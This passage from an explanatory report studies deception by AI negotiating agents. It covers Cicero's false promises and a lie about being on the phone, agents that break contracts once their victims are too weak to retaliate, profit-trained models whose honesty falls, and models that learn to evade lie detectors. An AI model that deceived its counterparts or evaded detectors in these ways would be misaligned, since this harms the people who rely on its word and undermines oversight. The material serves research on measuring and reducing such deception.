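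The claim that Cicero was "largely" honest is harder to test. A few selected examples show that the developers' precautions didn't prevent serious lies, but they can't establish how many of the 5,277 messages Cicero sent in the league were misleading. For the same reason, Park's description of Cicero as "a master of deception" goes beyond the evidence. Park and colleagues point out that Cicero finished game 438141 with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up, but they don't show how much deception contributed to this result.

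The rules are less of an excuse for the story about the phone call. Diplomacy players accept that others may lie about their moves, but it's much less clear that they accept being misled about whether they are talking to a person.

AFP's *AI systems are already deceiving us* (2024) reports that when the survey appeared in *Patterns*, Meta "did not contest" the claim about Cicero's deceptions. Meta called Cicero "purely a research project" with models trained only to play Diplomacy, and said it had no plans to use the research or its lessons in its products.

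Noam Brown had earlier been more optimistic about possible uses. He thought Cicero's technology could help personal assistants understand what customers want and make virtual characters more engaging, according to a news report carried by Prasashan.

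## How often did Cicero break its word, and did honesty cost it wins?

The cases that Park and colleagues selected don't show how often Cicero made false promises. Measuring that requires comparing a large number of promises with the moves that followed. It also matters whether honesty made Cicero win fewer games, because a developer will find it harder to keep an agent honest if lying wins more often.

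### What the league measured

Between 19 August and 13 October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous "blitz" league on webDiplomacy. Players had five minutes to negotiate each turn and finished a game within two hours. Cicero's average score was 25.8%, compared with 14.3% for an equal share among the seven players. Its 82 opponents averaged 12.4%, which follows from Cicero's score because the six opponents in each game shared the remaining 74.2%.

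Bakhtin and colleagues rank Cicero 10th of 83 competitors by average score. Six of the nine players above it had played only one game, so luck could explain much of their lead. Among the 19 who played at least five games, only one did better, with an average score of 35.1% over 11 games. Cicero also came first in an eight-game tournament with 21 participants.

So an agent built to be largely honest could beat most people in this format. But the league included no version of Cicero that was free to lie, so the results don't show whether honesty raised or lowered its score. Bakhtin and colleagues also report no count of the promises Cicero kept or broke.

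### Comparing promises with moves

Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues made such a count for *More Victories, Less Cooperation*. They recruited people from Diplomacy forums, paid them at least $70 a game, and ran 24 games. Two to four people played in each game, and copies of Cicero took the other seats. People filled 69 seats and Cicero filled 99, and together they sent 27,665 messages. Games typically ended after 14 turns, with ten minutes of negotiation per turn. Unlike the players in the league, these people knew a bot was present.

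To count broken promises, the team needed a program that could identify the promises in each message. Annotators translated 8,878 passages from earlier human games into Abstract Meaning Representation, a notation that records who does what to whom. The team used these translations to train a parser, a model that turns new messages into the same notation. If Germany agrees to move a fleet from the Skagerrak to Sweden, for example, the parser should extract that order. If Germany doesn't submit the order at the end of the turn, the program counts a broken promise. Agreeing to another player's proposal also counts as a promise.

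The human players also labelled their own messages as true, false or neutral, and said whether they thought each message they received was a lie.

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments detected | Lies, according to the sender | Lies, according to the recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to humans | 6,960 | 53 (0.76%) | – | 1,005 (14.4%) |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 77 (0.58%) | – | – |
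| Humans to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 (1.2%) | 273 (5.3%) | – |
| Humans to humans | 2,276 | 35 (1.5%) | 45 (2.0%) | 162 (7.1%) |

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* gives lower percentages for the lies people admitted to, 3.7% and 0.6%, because it divides both counts by all the messages humans sent. Dividing by the messages sent to each kind of recipient makes the comparison fairer. People still lied to Cicero more than twice as often as to each other.

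Per message, Cicero broke commitments to people about half as often as people broke commitments to each other. But it also sent about twice as many messages, 205 per seat in each game compared with 107 for a human. Per game, the difference almost disappears, with the program detecting 1.3 broken commitments for each Cicero seat and 1.4 for each human seat. The rate per message is the better guide to whether a player's next message is reliable, while the count per game is more useful to an opponent who wants to know whether that player will break a commitment at some point in the game.

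### What the count leaves out

To test the program, experts read 4,792 of the messages. The program had flagged 39 of them as broken commitments, and the experts agreed with 20, a precision of 0.51. It had missed another 8, so its recall was 0.71. Many of the false alarms were parsing errors. In one case, Italy promised to retreat to Budapest if Turkey forced its army out of Serbia, and the parser read this as a promise to move to Serbia.

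The two kinds of error partly cancel out. If the program was equally accurate on all messages, about 27 of Cicero's 53 flagged messages to people were real broken commitments, and it missed about 11 more, for a total of about 38, or 0.55% of the messages. The same correction lowers the rate between humans to about 1.1%, still twice Cicero's. These figures are rough because they depend on only 28 confirmed cases. The parser was also trained on human messages, and the team doesn't separately report its accuracy on Cicero's.

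The percentages would be higher if the team had divided by the number of promises instead of the number of messages, because many messages promise nothing. In the human games used to train the parser, about half of the passages contained no move, and only 598 of the 8,878 described one completely. If a tenth of Cicero's messages to people contained a definite promise, then breaking its word in 0.76% of messages would mean breaking 7.6% of its promises. We don't know the real proportion for either Cicero or the humans, so we can't be sure that Cicero kept a larger share of its promises than the humans did.

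The program also missed betrayals that didn't involve a specific move. In one game, a human playing Italy deceived Cicero by accepting an alliance, which gave the program no order to check. The program looked back only one message, so it could miss agreements reached over a long exchange. In another conversation, France and Germany agreed to keep their units away from their shared border, and Germany then moved into the Ruhr.

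A program that checks only moves would probably miss most of the lies people tell in Diplomacy, and it may miss a similar share of Cicero's. In 2020, Denis Peskov and colleagues published a dataset of twelve games between people, who labelled 842 of their own 17,289 messages as lies, or 4.9%. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025) sorted these lies by keyword in *Should I Trust You?* and found that only 286 were about moves. Others included false excuses and feigned loyalty, and more than half fitted none of the named categories. Keywords are a crude way to sort lies, so these counts are rough.

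### Broken promises are not all lies

A detected broken commitment could be a lie or a sincere promise the sender later dropped. We can partly tell the two apart for the human players by using the labels they gave their own messages. In a sample of 1,611 messages that people sent in four of the games, experts found 16 they considered lies, but the senders had labelled only 3 of these as lies. One player, as England, wrote that they were holding London, labelled this as true, and then moved the army to Edinburgh. Some senders may have mislabelled their messages, but *More Victories, Less Cooperation* concludes that people were sometimes honest at first and later decided to break their word.

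People change their minds after making promises, as Cicero's developers said Cicero did. Wongkamjan and colleagues recorded Cicero's plans to study persuasion, but they don't report checking its promises against those plans. The 0.76% therefore combines false promises and changes of plan in unknown proportions.

Their 2025 follow-up, *Should I Trust You?*, takes a different approach to detecting lies. It uses Cicero's own value function, the model that estimates each player's final score, to look for offers that are too good to be true. Suppose France asks England to leave London empty and promises to attack Germany. The method calculates three numbers:

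- **Bait:** how much England would gain by agreeing if France kept its promise. If England's expected score would rise from 0.15 to 0.18, the bait is 0.03.
- **Switch:** how much England would lose if it agreed and France broke the promise. If its score would be 0.10 instead of 0.18, the switch is 0.08.
- **Edge:** how much France would gain from England's agreement if France attacked anyway. If France's score would rise from 0.20 to 0.24, the edge is 0.04.

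A classifier combines these numbers with the message's text. In a test on 1,000 human messages containing 80 lies, it caught 19 lies and raised one false alarm. Of the 61 lies it missed, 41 contained no explicit proposal that the method could evaluate.

Wongkamjan and colleagues then ran the classifier on data from Meta, which they say contains messages from both people and Cicero. It flagged 1.4% of the messages. Human reviewers compared promises with final orders and confirmed about 73% of the flagged messages. But the researchers don't report separate results for people and Cicero, so these figures don't give us a new rate for Cicero. The method might be well suited to finding the broken promises that gained Cicero the most, because it uses the same value function that Cicero used to choose its moves.

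### A low rate and serious cases

The low rate is consistent with the false promises that Park and colleagues found, because someone looking for striking examples could still find plenty. If 0.76% of Cicero's 5,277 league messages were broken commitments, that would be about 40, or one per game. Correcting for the detector's errors would lower this to about 29.

The program would also have missed some of the cases Park and colleagues describe. It could check Cicero's promise to support the North Sea, but not its story about being on the phone, and probably not a general promise of non-aggression.

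The percentage of messages that break a promise is also a poor measure of harm. A player might send a hundred accurate messages about minor moves and one false promise that makes an ally lose three supply centres. The accurate messages may even make the false one more effective by giving the ally a reason to trust it. A better measure would weight each broken promise by how much it harmed the player who relied on it. The value function could provide a rough estimate of that harm, but neither study reports one for Cicero.

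### Why did people suspect Cicero more?

People thought 14.4% of Cicero's messages were lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other humans. The program's results showed the reverse, and there are good reasons not to measure honesty by these suspicions.

People were poor at spotting each other's lies. Recipients identified only 5 of the 45 messages that senders had labelled as lies. If they had flagged the same number of messages at random, they would have caught about 3.

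They were much better at spotting the bot. On a scale where 1 is perfect, their average score for identifying Cicero rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 at the end of the game. They may have distrusted a player more once they thought it was a machine.

Cicero's messages also gave people reasons to be suspicious. *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (Lee, 2024) quotes Jonathan May, one of the researchers, who called what Cicero says over a game "garbage" and said it didn't reflect what Cicero was doing. In a survey with 42 responses, 17% agreed that the AI players communicated transparently, compared with 45% for human players. Someone who receives a message that contradicts the previous one may well label it a lie, although it could be an error.

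May's description is hard to reconcile with such a low rate of broken commitments, unless much of Cicero's talk was too vague or confused to count as a promise. If so, the low rate would partly reflect poor communication.

### Did tactics make honesty affordable?

According to *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Cicero won 20 of the 24 games mainly because it was better at tactics. The number of wins overstates its advantage, because Cicero had 99 of the 168 seats. If every seat had been equally likely to win, a copy of Cicero would still have won about 14 games. The chance of winning 20 or more would then have been about 1%, so Cicero was probably the stronger player. It also averaged more supply centres than humans did with each of the seven powers. The gap was largest for Austria (7.9 centres for Cicero and 1.0 for humans) and smallest for Italy (4.1 and 3.9).

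The researchers also ran 180 games between copies of Cicero to find out how much its messages mattered. In each game, three copies could send messages and four could not. The three talked in ordinary English in 60 games, sent only messages about moves in another 60, and sent random messages from old games in the rest. Messages about moves did best, adding 0.2 supply centres compared with random messages. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.5 to 0.9, so the true effect could be zero. By comparison, playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres.

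This suggests that what Cicero said hardly affected its results against other copies of Cicero. That may not hold against people, who may respond more to a good argument or a broken promise. The researchers planned to have humans play against a version that could send only messages about moves, but they report no results.

Meta's simulations suggest that the effect of talking depends heavily on the opponents. Bakhtin and colleagues put one agent in games with six copies of another. In some games the six were imitation agents, which chose their moves and messages by copying people. In others they were copies of Cicero. An equal share of the score would again be 14.3%.

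| Version of the single agent | Score against six imitation agents | Score against six copies of Cicero |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Cicero | 32.0% | 14.3% |
| No intents and no message filters | 35.5% | 14.5% |
| Sends no messages | 13.7% | – |
| Neither sends nor reads messages | 10.8% | 10.5% |
| Sends about four times as many messages | 50.4% | 15.7% |

Cicero's score fell by more than half when it stopped sending messages in games against imitation agents. When it played against copies of itself, even sending four times as many messages made little difference.

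The second row comes closest to testing whether honesty reduced Cicero's score. This version's language model didn't know the planned moves, and no filter removed messages that contradicted them, so its messages should have been less consistent with its moves. It scored slightly better than standard Cicero against imitation agents, but each score has a margin of error of nearly 2 points, so the difference could be chance. Bakhtin and colleagues also point out that an agent without filters sends more messages. This raises its score against imitation agents whatever the messages say, because those agents had learned that people who exchange many friendly messages usually cooperate.

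The measures that kept Cicero's words close to its plans therefore had no clear effect on its results in simulation. But neither type of opponent was likely to punish a lie as a person would. Cicero's value function did not take in past conversations, and the imitation agents responded mainly to the number of messages. If honesty helps a player because people remember who deceived them, these games would not show most of that benefit. They would also not show much of the benefit of a well-planned lie, because the less consistent version contradicted its plans by mistake, not by choosing lies that would help it win.

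Some evidence suggests that talking to people helped Cicero. For the league games, Bakhtin and colleagues compared the orders Cicero submitted with those it would have chosen before any conversation that turn. They counted the times that one player supported another's move and the other player made it. Conversation raised this number from about 2.1 to 2.6 per game, which was still below the average of 3.5 for the human players Cicero was beating.

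### The price of being unpersuasive

Humans were better than Cicero at persuading human players to change their moves. Before each round of negotiation in the 24 games, players entered the moves they planned to make. The researchers counted an attempt at persuasion as successful if the recipient adopted a suggested move that was not in their original plan. Humans succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts to persuade other humans, while Cicero succeeded in 10.9%. Cicero was also harder to persuade than humans were, and humans succeeded in 8.6% of their attempts to persuade it.

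Factors other than honesty may explain some of this gap. Many people had identified Cicero as a bot, and they thought it lied twice as often as humans did. They may have rejected good suggestions for those reasons, or because the messages were confused. Humans may also have persuaded each other with honest arguments.

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* doesn't compare how often honest and dishonest attempts succeeded. That comparison would help show whether Cicero's honesty limited its influence, but it wouldn't settle the question, because people probably lie in different situations from those where they tell the truth.

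*We need to talk about Cicero* argues that, other things being equal, a player who occasionally deceives will do better than one who never does. It cites Cicero's success as evidence, reasoning that because the agent was optimised for winning, its mix of honesty and deception should be close to the best one. But Cicero's language model was never rewarded for winning, so nothing adjusted how often it lied towards the most effective rate. The essay also says it has no data on what that rate would be.

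Andrew Goff's claim that Cicero performed better when it didn't lie suggests the opposite, but he gave no figures either. Meta could have tested this with a version of Cicero that plans attacks as usual but gives its language model whichever false intent would most improve the attack's chances. If that version scored no better against people than the standard one, honesty would not have reduced Cicero's score in this setting. Without such a test, we know only that Cicero did well despite any disadvantage from honesty.

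### Longer games and lasting reputations

Most online Diplomacy is much slower than Cicero's league. In the 249 online games studied in *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal* (2015), a season lasted nine days on average. Half of the games had more than 515 messages, and over half of the non-trivial messages were at least five sentences long.

Bakhtin and colleagues expect longer negotiation periods to be harder for an agent like Cicero, because players discuss their plans in more detail. With days to think, people could compare what Cicero had told each of them and notice contradictions that are easier to miss in short turns. They could also find better moves, which would reduce Cicero's tactical advantage and make it rely more on persuasion.

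This could make honesty either less or more of a disadvantage. Players with more time are more likely to catch a lie, but an agent that can't win through tactics alone has more to gain from a successful one. Cicero probably had unusually little need to lie because it was tactically stronger than its opponents. If an agent is only as good as its opponents at everything else, a few well-chosen lies may decide whether it wins.

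Honesty should have a clearer advantage when agents have lasting reputations. Cicero's league was anonymous, so neither betrayal nor honesty in one game could affect whether its next opponents trusted it. If everyone could look up an agent's record, other players might refuse to cooperate with it in dozens of later games because of a false promise.

But Cicero was poorly equipped for such a setting, since its planner didn't account for how a broken promise would affect a relationship even within one game. According to Lee, people lied to Cicero more once they recognised it as an AI, and *More Victories, Less Cooperation* suggests they believed it wouldn't hold a grudge. If its reputation carried over between games, more opponents would know from the first turn that they could deceive Cicero without losing its cooperation later.

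## Do different rewards or penalties make negotiating agents more honest?

DeepMind built Diplomacy agents that punished players for breaking promises, and measured how the punishment changed what a player could gain by breaking them. Other researchers have changed the rewards used in training to favor profit, fairness, honesty or a chosen bargaining style.

### Punishing broken agreements

The DeepMind agents, which Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) describe in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game*, don't write English. They make formal contracts about the coming turn, so a program can check exactly whether each side kept its word. The researchers tried two ways of reaching a contract:

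- **Mutual Proposal:** two players can agree only on peace, which bars each from entering provinces the other occupies or supply centres it owns, and from helping anyone else to do so. Peace takes effect if both propose it.
- **Propose-Choose:** each player may offer every other player one contract that fixes all the orders both of them will give. Each then picks one contract from those it offered or received, and a contract takes effect if both sides pick it.

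To judge a contract, an agent simulates the next turn with and without it and estimates how the contract would change each side's chance of winning. Under Propose-Choose, it favours contracts with a high product of the two gains. A contract that adds 4 percentage points to France's chance and 1 to England's has a product of 4, while one that adds 2 and 3 has a product of 6. The second is more balanced, so England is more likely to accept it.

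When contracts were binding, agents that could make them won up to 2.49 times as often as similar agents that couldn't. Kramár and colleagues then made the contracts non-binding and added agents that were programmed, rather than trained, to break them. The Conditional Deviator assumes that its partner will keep the contract, and breaks it whenever its best move overall gives even a slightly better chance of winning than its best permitted move. Cicero, by comparison, needed a modest gain before it broke a promise. Conditional Deviators won two to three times as often as agents that always kept their contracts.

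The researchers tested two defences. One type of agent refuses all further contracts with a player that has broken one with it. The other, the Sanctioning Agent, spends the rest of the game trying both to win and to make the offender lose. It picks the move with the highest value of

own chance of winning − α × offender's chance of winning, with α = 1

Suppose one move gives the victim a 20% chance and the offender 30%, and another gives them 18% and 22%. The first scores −10 and the second −4, so the Sanctioning Agent picks the second. It lowers its own chance by 2 percentage points to lower the offender's by 8.

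Refusing contracts greatly reduced the Conditional Deviators' advantage and sometimes removed it. Sanctions worked better. When most players were Sanctioning Agents, a Conditional Deviator won less often than the Sanctioning Agents did.

A less impulsive agent might still profit from betrayal, so Kramár and colleagues built the Learned Deviator. It keeps its contracts until the immediate gain from breaking one exceeds a set threshold and its partners' ability to retaliate falls below another. They tested many pairs of thresholds in games with one Learned Deviator and six Sanctioning Agents. At the best settings, it won only 1.7% more often than a Sanctioning Agent under Mutual Proposal, where it kept 99.8% of its contracts, and 1.0% more often under Propose-Choose, where it kept 99.7%.

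The Learned Deviator became almost entirely reliable, even though its only goal was still to win, but only while its partners could hurt it. It broke a contract in some of the Mutual Proposal games. On average, these games lasted 101 turns and it first broke a contract in turn 82. It won 53% of them.

The sanctions also depend on victims being willing to punish an offender even though doing so lowers their own chance of winning. Kramár and colleagues therefore warn that agents that kept learning might stop punishing or start breaking contracts themselves. They describe a population of Sanctioning Agents as only near an equilibrium.

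Applying sanctions to ordinary conversation would be harder. The program that Wongkamjan and colleagues used to find broken promises in Diplomacy messages was correct in only half of the cases it flagged. An agent that used it to decide whom to punish for the rest of the game would often punish players who had kept their word.

*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) tested a milder penalty on language models acting as merchants, whose reputation fell when they made false claims. After a fall, the merchant received a note that pointed to its last change but didn't mention honesty. Merchants became honest while their reputation was falling, but went back to fabricating claims once it recovered. Adding a memory made honesty stable among those that had fabricated the most. When the note stated an honesty rule instead, merchants became honest even in a comparison group where lying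 carried no penalty, so they were following the instruction, not responding to the penalty.

### Training for profit

A company that sells a bargaining agent usually can't decide how other agents will punish lies, but it can choose its own agent's reward. Profit is an attractive reward. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained a language model to buy goods cheaply. When the model reached a deal, it captured 84% of the available gain, compared with 44% for GPT-5.4, the strongest proprietary model in the comparison.

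*Used Car Salesbots?* also measured how training affects honesty. A buyer and a seller haggle over an item such as a bag of rice, and each has a price limit beyond which it would lose money. In each round, both write a message and name a price, and they trade at the midpoint of the two prices once the buyer's bid reaches the seller's price. The trained agent's reward is its share of the gap between the two limits, or zero if there is no deal. For example, if the seller's limit is $2, the buyer's is $3, and they trade at $2.40, the buyer's reward is 0.6.

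The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, against an untrained copy of itself. GPT-5.2 read the conversations and the true limits, then rated honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (helping the other side even against one's own interest). Withholding information without lying scored 2.

Training the buyer lowered the price by about 45% of the gap between the two sides' price limits, and the buyer's honesty rating fell by 0.35. Training the seller raised the price by 35% or 47% of that gap, depending on the algorithm, and the seller's honesty rating fell by up to 0.72. With one algorithm, the average price rose above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer typically lost money.

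In these conversations, the trained side was given both limits and its partner was given only its own. The trained buyer also got lower prices when the researchers changed what information each side had, although the effect shrank to between 12% and 31% of the gap. So it had learned something more general than how to exploit one information advantage.

When one model learned to play both roles against itself, it closed fewer deals, and the two sides' combined gain fell by up to 14% of the gap. The hard bargaining of the 2017 bots similarly left both players with less. Training included a small penalty for departing from the original model, but honesty still fell.

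It's less clear that the trained models told more lies. *Used Car Salesbots?* reports that their messages stayed bland while their price offers became more extreme. GPT-5.2 rated their honesty with access to both, so the greedier offers may partly explain the lower ratings. It is also hard to separate dishonesty from hard bargaining in the 2017 bots' feints.

Other experiments give mixed results. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to win over simulated audiences. A 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, and deception increased even when the models had instructions to stay truthful. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) found no clear increase in deception after training that favoured business results. Estimated deception rose by up to 8 percentage points, but the change could have been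 chance, and according to the paper, the result depends on the small scale of the training.

A profit reward should encourage lying more when lying earns more. In *PieArena*, which tested models without training them to negotiate, telling one more lie per message than the other side was associated with a share of the deal about 3 percentage points larger. This advantage is small and may not be caused by the lies themselves. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), explicit permission to deceive made GPT-5 more deceptive as a bidding agent but did not help it win more often.

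Rewards can also produce unwanted behavior. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) found that reinforcement learning made a model less selective about which deals it accepted. The reward was zero both for sensibly walking away and for accepting a deal that lost money, so training did not favor walking away. The paper proposes a penalty for deals that lose money but doesn't test it. A reward based only on the final price similarly gives honest and dishonest bargaining the same score if they lead to the same price.

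### Training for fairness or a style

He et al. tried a different reward in the 2017 object game. One bot learned to maximise its own points and another to keep the two players' points equal, and both lost a point if the talks failed. These bots learned to write word by word, as the original bots did. He et al. also built versions that first picked a move, such as "propose one book and two hats", and then found a sentence to express it. The table gives the results with human partners.

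| Bot | Bot's average points | Human's average points | Conversations ending in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, word by word | 4.7 | 5.0 | 70% |
| Own points, word by word | 2.9 | 1.8 | 33% |
| Equal points, word by word | 5.7 | 5.9 | 79% |
| Imitation, move first | 5.2 | 5.0 | 67% |
| Own points, move first | 3.3 | 2.3 | 38% |
| Equal points, move first | 4.2 | 5.4 | 77% |
| Two people | 5.5 | 5.3 | 78% |

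In this game, the word-by-word bot trained for equality earned almost twice as many points with people as the one trained to maximise its own score. Most of the equality-trained bot's offers were reasonable, and people accepted them immediately.

The fairness reward worked less well elsewhere. The move-first version gave its human partners 1.2 points more than it kept. He and colleagues also had bots haggle with people over goods advertised on Craigslist, a website for classified adverts. They scored prices on a scale where 0 is the midpoint between the two sides' targets, 1 is the bot's target and −1 is its partner's. With real people, the word-by-word bot that imitated people averaged −0.32. The one trained for fairness, which had learned against a simulated partner, averaged −0.62, even further from an even split.

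He and colleagues didn't measure deception. In principle, a fairness reward gives a bot less reason to mislead its partner, because winning an unfairly large share would lower its reward. But a bot could still mislead its partner to reach an equal split, or to correct an outcome that favoured the other side.

Fairness is easy to calculate from the final scores, but many qualities a user might want in a negotiator are harder to put into a formula. In *Reward Design with Language Models*, Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) used a language model, GPT-3, to supply the reward instead. They gave it three example negotiations from the object game, each marked yes or no for whether the agent had bargained in a certain style, with a short explanation. After each practice negotiation, GPT-3 labelled the learning agent's behaviour in the same way, and the agent received a reward of 1 for yes and 0 for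 no.

| Style | Definition used to check the result | Agent's points minus partner's | Negotiations ending in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versatile | Never repeats a proposal | 0.17 | 98% |
| Push-over | Gets fewer points than its partner | −2.95 | 100% |
| Competitive | Gets more points than its partner | 2.92 | 88% |
| Stubborn | Repeats the same proposal | 1.36 | 82% |

The agents showed the intended style in 80% of negotiations, close to the 84% achieved with an exact formula for each style. In a pilot study, ten people picked their own styles, including "polite" and "considerate". On a five-point scale, they rated the agent trained for their style 3.7 on average, and one trained for the opposite style 1.6. A developer can therefore use a few labelled examples to considerably change how an agent bargains. However, the partner stayed the same throughout training, and honesty wasn't among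 the styles in the main experiment.

These agents also had little opportunity to lie. They exchanged only simple moves such as "propose", "insist" and "agree", so they couldn't make false statements about what an object was worth to them. They could still ask for things they didn't need. In one printed example, the push-over agent asks for three balls and a book that is worth nothing to it, then accepts a counter-offer that gives its partner the book. The 2017 feints followed the same pattern, but this agent was rewarded for scoring fewer points than its partner. The pattern alone is therefore weak evidence that an agent has learned to trick anyone.

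### Separating the plan from the wording

Yarats and Lewis (2017) followed up the original object-game experiment with *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue*, which separated what a bot proposes from how it says it, so that the reward would not damage its English. Their bot first picks one of 50 codes and then writes a sentence to match. It learned the codes from what tended to happen after a message, so two differently worded requests for the hat can share a code. During reinforcement learning, the reward changed only how the bot picked codes.

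This kept the language close to human English while the bot's scores rose. It also made the bot less repetitive, with repeated messages in only 1% of conversations, compared with 12% for a bot trained by a method like the original one. With simulated endings, or rollouts, the bot averaged 7.45 points against people, compared with 6.99 for an older-style bot with rollouts and 6.64 for people playing each other. Yarats and Lewis don't report what the bots' partners scored, so the higher scores may have come at the partners' expense.

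The separation did not stop the models from opening with agreement and then changing the terms, as the 2017 bots had done. For example, when one player offered the other two hats, the reply might be "Okay deal, so I get 3 hats". Yarats and Lewis found this only in models that used rollouts, which supports the suspicion that the behavior came partly from choosing messages by their simulated results.

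Rollouts can also lead a bot to tell the truth. In one conversation between two bots, one had no use for the four balls. It offered them to its partner at once and later wrote, truthfully, "The balls are worthless". It scored 9 points by getting the book, and its partner scored 10 with the hat and the balls. Telling the truth helped because the two valued different things. Rewarding a bot for its own points doesn't always discourage honesty, and is most likely to do so when both players want the same object.

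He and colleagues built bots that chose a negotiating move before putting it into words. When trained to win points for themselves, these bots wrote better English than the version that generated its messages word by word, but they still insisted on their offers until most people gave up.

Controlling the moves also leaves factual claims largely uncontrolled. In the Craigslist task, a move could specify an exact price, but the move for answering a question didn't specify the answer. The bot then picked a sentence that a person had written in a similar conversation. If a buyer asked whether a bicycle had scratches, the bot might repeat what somebody had said about a different bicycle. Some of the human messages appealed to sympathy, such as one from a buyer who wanted an item for a sick mother. A bot that reused this message would be lying, even with no reward for lying. Cicero's intents also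 left factual claims largely uncontrolled.

However, separating out the moves lets a developer add explicit rules. He et al. combined an imitation bot with a rule to make small concessions. In the object game, it reached a deal in 72% of conversations and averaged 5.2 points, the same average as its human partners. A similar rule could ban the bot from asking for objects that are worthless to it. This would stop the 2017 feints without retraining, although a partner who knew about the rule could learn more about the bot's values from its requests.

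### Penalising deception directly

A reward can also include deception itself, if there is a way to measure it. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* proposes a measure called belief misalignment, which compares what a listener believes before and after a conversation with the truth:

M = (final error − initial error) / number of messages by the speaker

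The error is the total distance between the listener's beliefs and the facts. In the main training task, a seller tries to persuade a buyer to view a house that has five relevant features. Suppose the house has no garage, and the buyer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that it does. A false message that raises this estimate to 90% increases the buyer's error by 0.4, while a truthful message that lowers it to 10% reduces the error by 0.4. If the seller says nothing, the error stays the same.

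A language model estimates what the buyer believes. Across 60 conversations, the resulting scores correlated at 0.79 with people's ratings of deception, compared with 0.74 for the next-best measure. The researchers then used the measure to train Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, as the seller. They rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1, so a score of 0.40 doesn't mean that 40% of statements were false.

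| Model | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Standard version trained to follow instructions | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Imitation of filtered conversations | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| KTO, trained for task reward | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| KTO, trained for task reward and low deception | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| PPO, trained for low deception | 0.40 | 0.11 |

KTO and PPO are training algorithms. The last model's deception score was 77.6% lower than the standard instruction-following version's and 74% lower than the original model's, the largest reduction among these experiments.

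The paper says that the improvement came without a significant sacrifice in performance, but the task reward fell by nearly a quarter, from 0.52 to 0.40. Greater honesty may not have caused this fall, because a model trained with KTO for task reward alone also scored 0.40. The training itself may have made the models worse at the task, whatever they were trained for. The model that imitated filtered conversations kept its full task reward and still reduced its misalignment score by about 40%. This suggests that choosing better examples can make a seller more honest with little loss of task reward, even if it reduces deception less than training directly against it.

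The reduction was measured on new conversations in the same house-showing task, so we don't know whether the model would also become more honest when dividing books, hats and balls. A buyer has a strong claim to know whether a house has a garage, but bargainers normally keep their own limits private. Penalising belief misalignment rewards an agent for correcting false beliefs as well as for not creating them. In the object game, this would encourage a bot to announce that the books are worthless to it, which could weaken its position. A developer who wanted to let agents withhold information would need a measure that penalised only messages that made the listener's beliefs less accurate.

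Training had a more modest effect in *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives*. The untrained model deceived in 51% of cases when it had an incentive to. Only fine-tuning towards honesty with a reward based on outcomes clearly lowered that rate, to 40%.

The size of the penalty needed probably depends on how well an agent can do honestly. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studied this in tasks with checkable answers, not in negotiation. It predicts that a model will stay honest if the ratio of the honest payoff to the bluffing payoff, r/b, is above 1/p, where p is the model's success rate before reinforcement learning. We would expect this if honest work earns r only when it succeeds and a bluff always earns b, because honesty then has the higher average payoff when p × r is greater than b. The honest payoff must be at least 30% larger than the bluffing payoff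 if the success rate is 77%, but only about 16% larger if it is 86%.

In the experiments, models stopped being honest close to the predicted ratios. Some began to bluff but became honest again as their success rate improved. If bargaining works similarly, a skilled negotiator needs a smaller penalty for lying than a weak one does to stay honest. This fits the suggestion that Cicero's tactical strength allowed it to be honest and still do well.

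### Honesty or evasion?

Developers can penalize only the deception they detect, so an agent might learn to avoid detection instead of becoming honest. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) concludes that training with a lie detector can have either result. Its analysis of an example suggests why. The detector's output depended strongly on whether a response was true, and the detector also worked on material unlike its training data. But it also relied partly on misleading cues, and the researchers could write a response by hand that fooled it. A model that found such cues during training could lower its penalty without telling fewer lies.

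*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* reports that a model's lies succeeded more often after training meant to encourage honesty. In its control condition, the share of lies that succeeded rose from 41% to 76% after fine-tuning on conversations graded for deception. The same training aimed at business results raised it to 77%, so the paper attributes the increase to the graded conversations rather than the training's goal. Detection fell slightly, but this could have been chance, so the model may have become more convincing without learning to evade detection.

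The 77.6% reduction in belief misalignment is open to the same doubt, because the seller was trained and tested on the same measure. The seller could have learned phrases that led the language model to estimate that a buyer's beliefs were more accurate than a human buyer's would be. Having people rate the retrained seller's conversations, or testing what human buyers believed after talking to it, would help rule this out.

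Better detection solves only part of the problem. In Kramár and colleagues' experiment, the Learned Deviator waited to break contracts until its victims were too weak to punish it effectively, even though they could see every breach.

In the object game, a developer could check many statements without a fallible detector, because the game's software stores what every object is worth to each player. A program could penalise a bot for saying that a worthless book was worth 2 points, however convincing its wording. But the bot could avoid the penalty by asking for the book without stating its value, as the 2017 bots did.

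## Do language models trained to be honest stay honest when they bargain?

Cicero's developers built it for one game. Companies now sell general-purpose language models trained to be helpful and honest in many kinds of conversation, and a user can have one negotiate by describing the task in a prompt. Such a model usually has no planner to supply its intentions and no filter to compare its messages with its actions. If it bargains honestly, its general training has carried over to a situation that the training may hardly have covered.

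Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that honesty training carries over unevenly to bargaining. The same model may refuse to fix prices with a rival and still invent a competitor's quote to get a discount from a supplier.

### Diplomacy without special training

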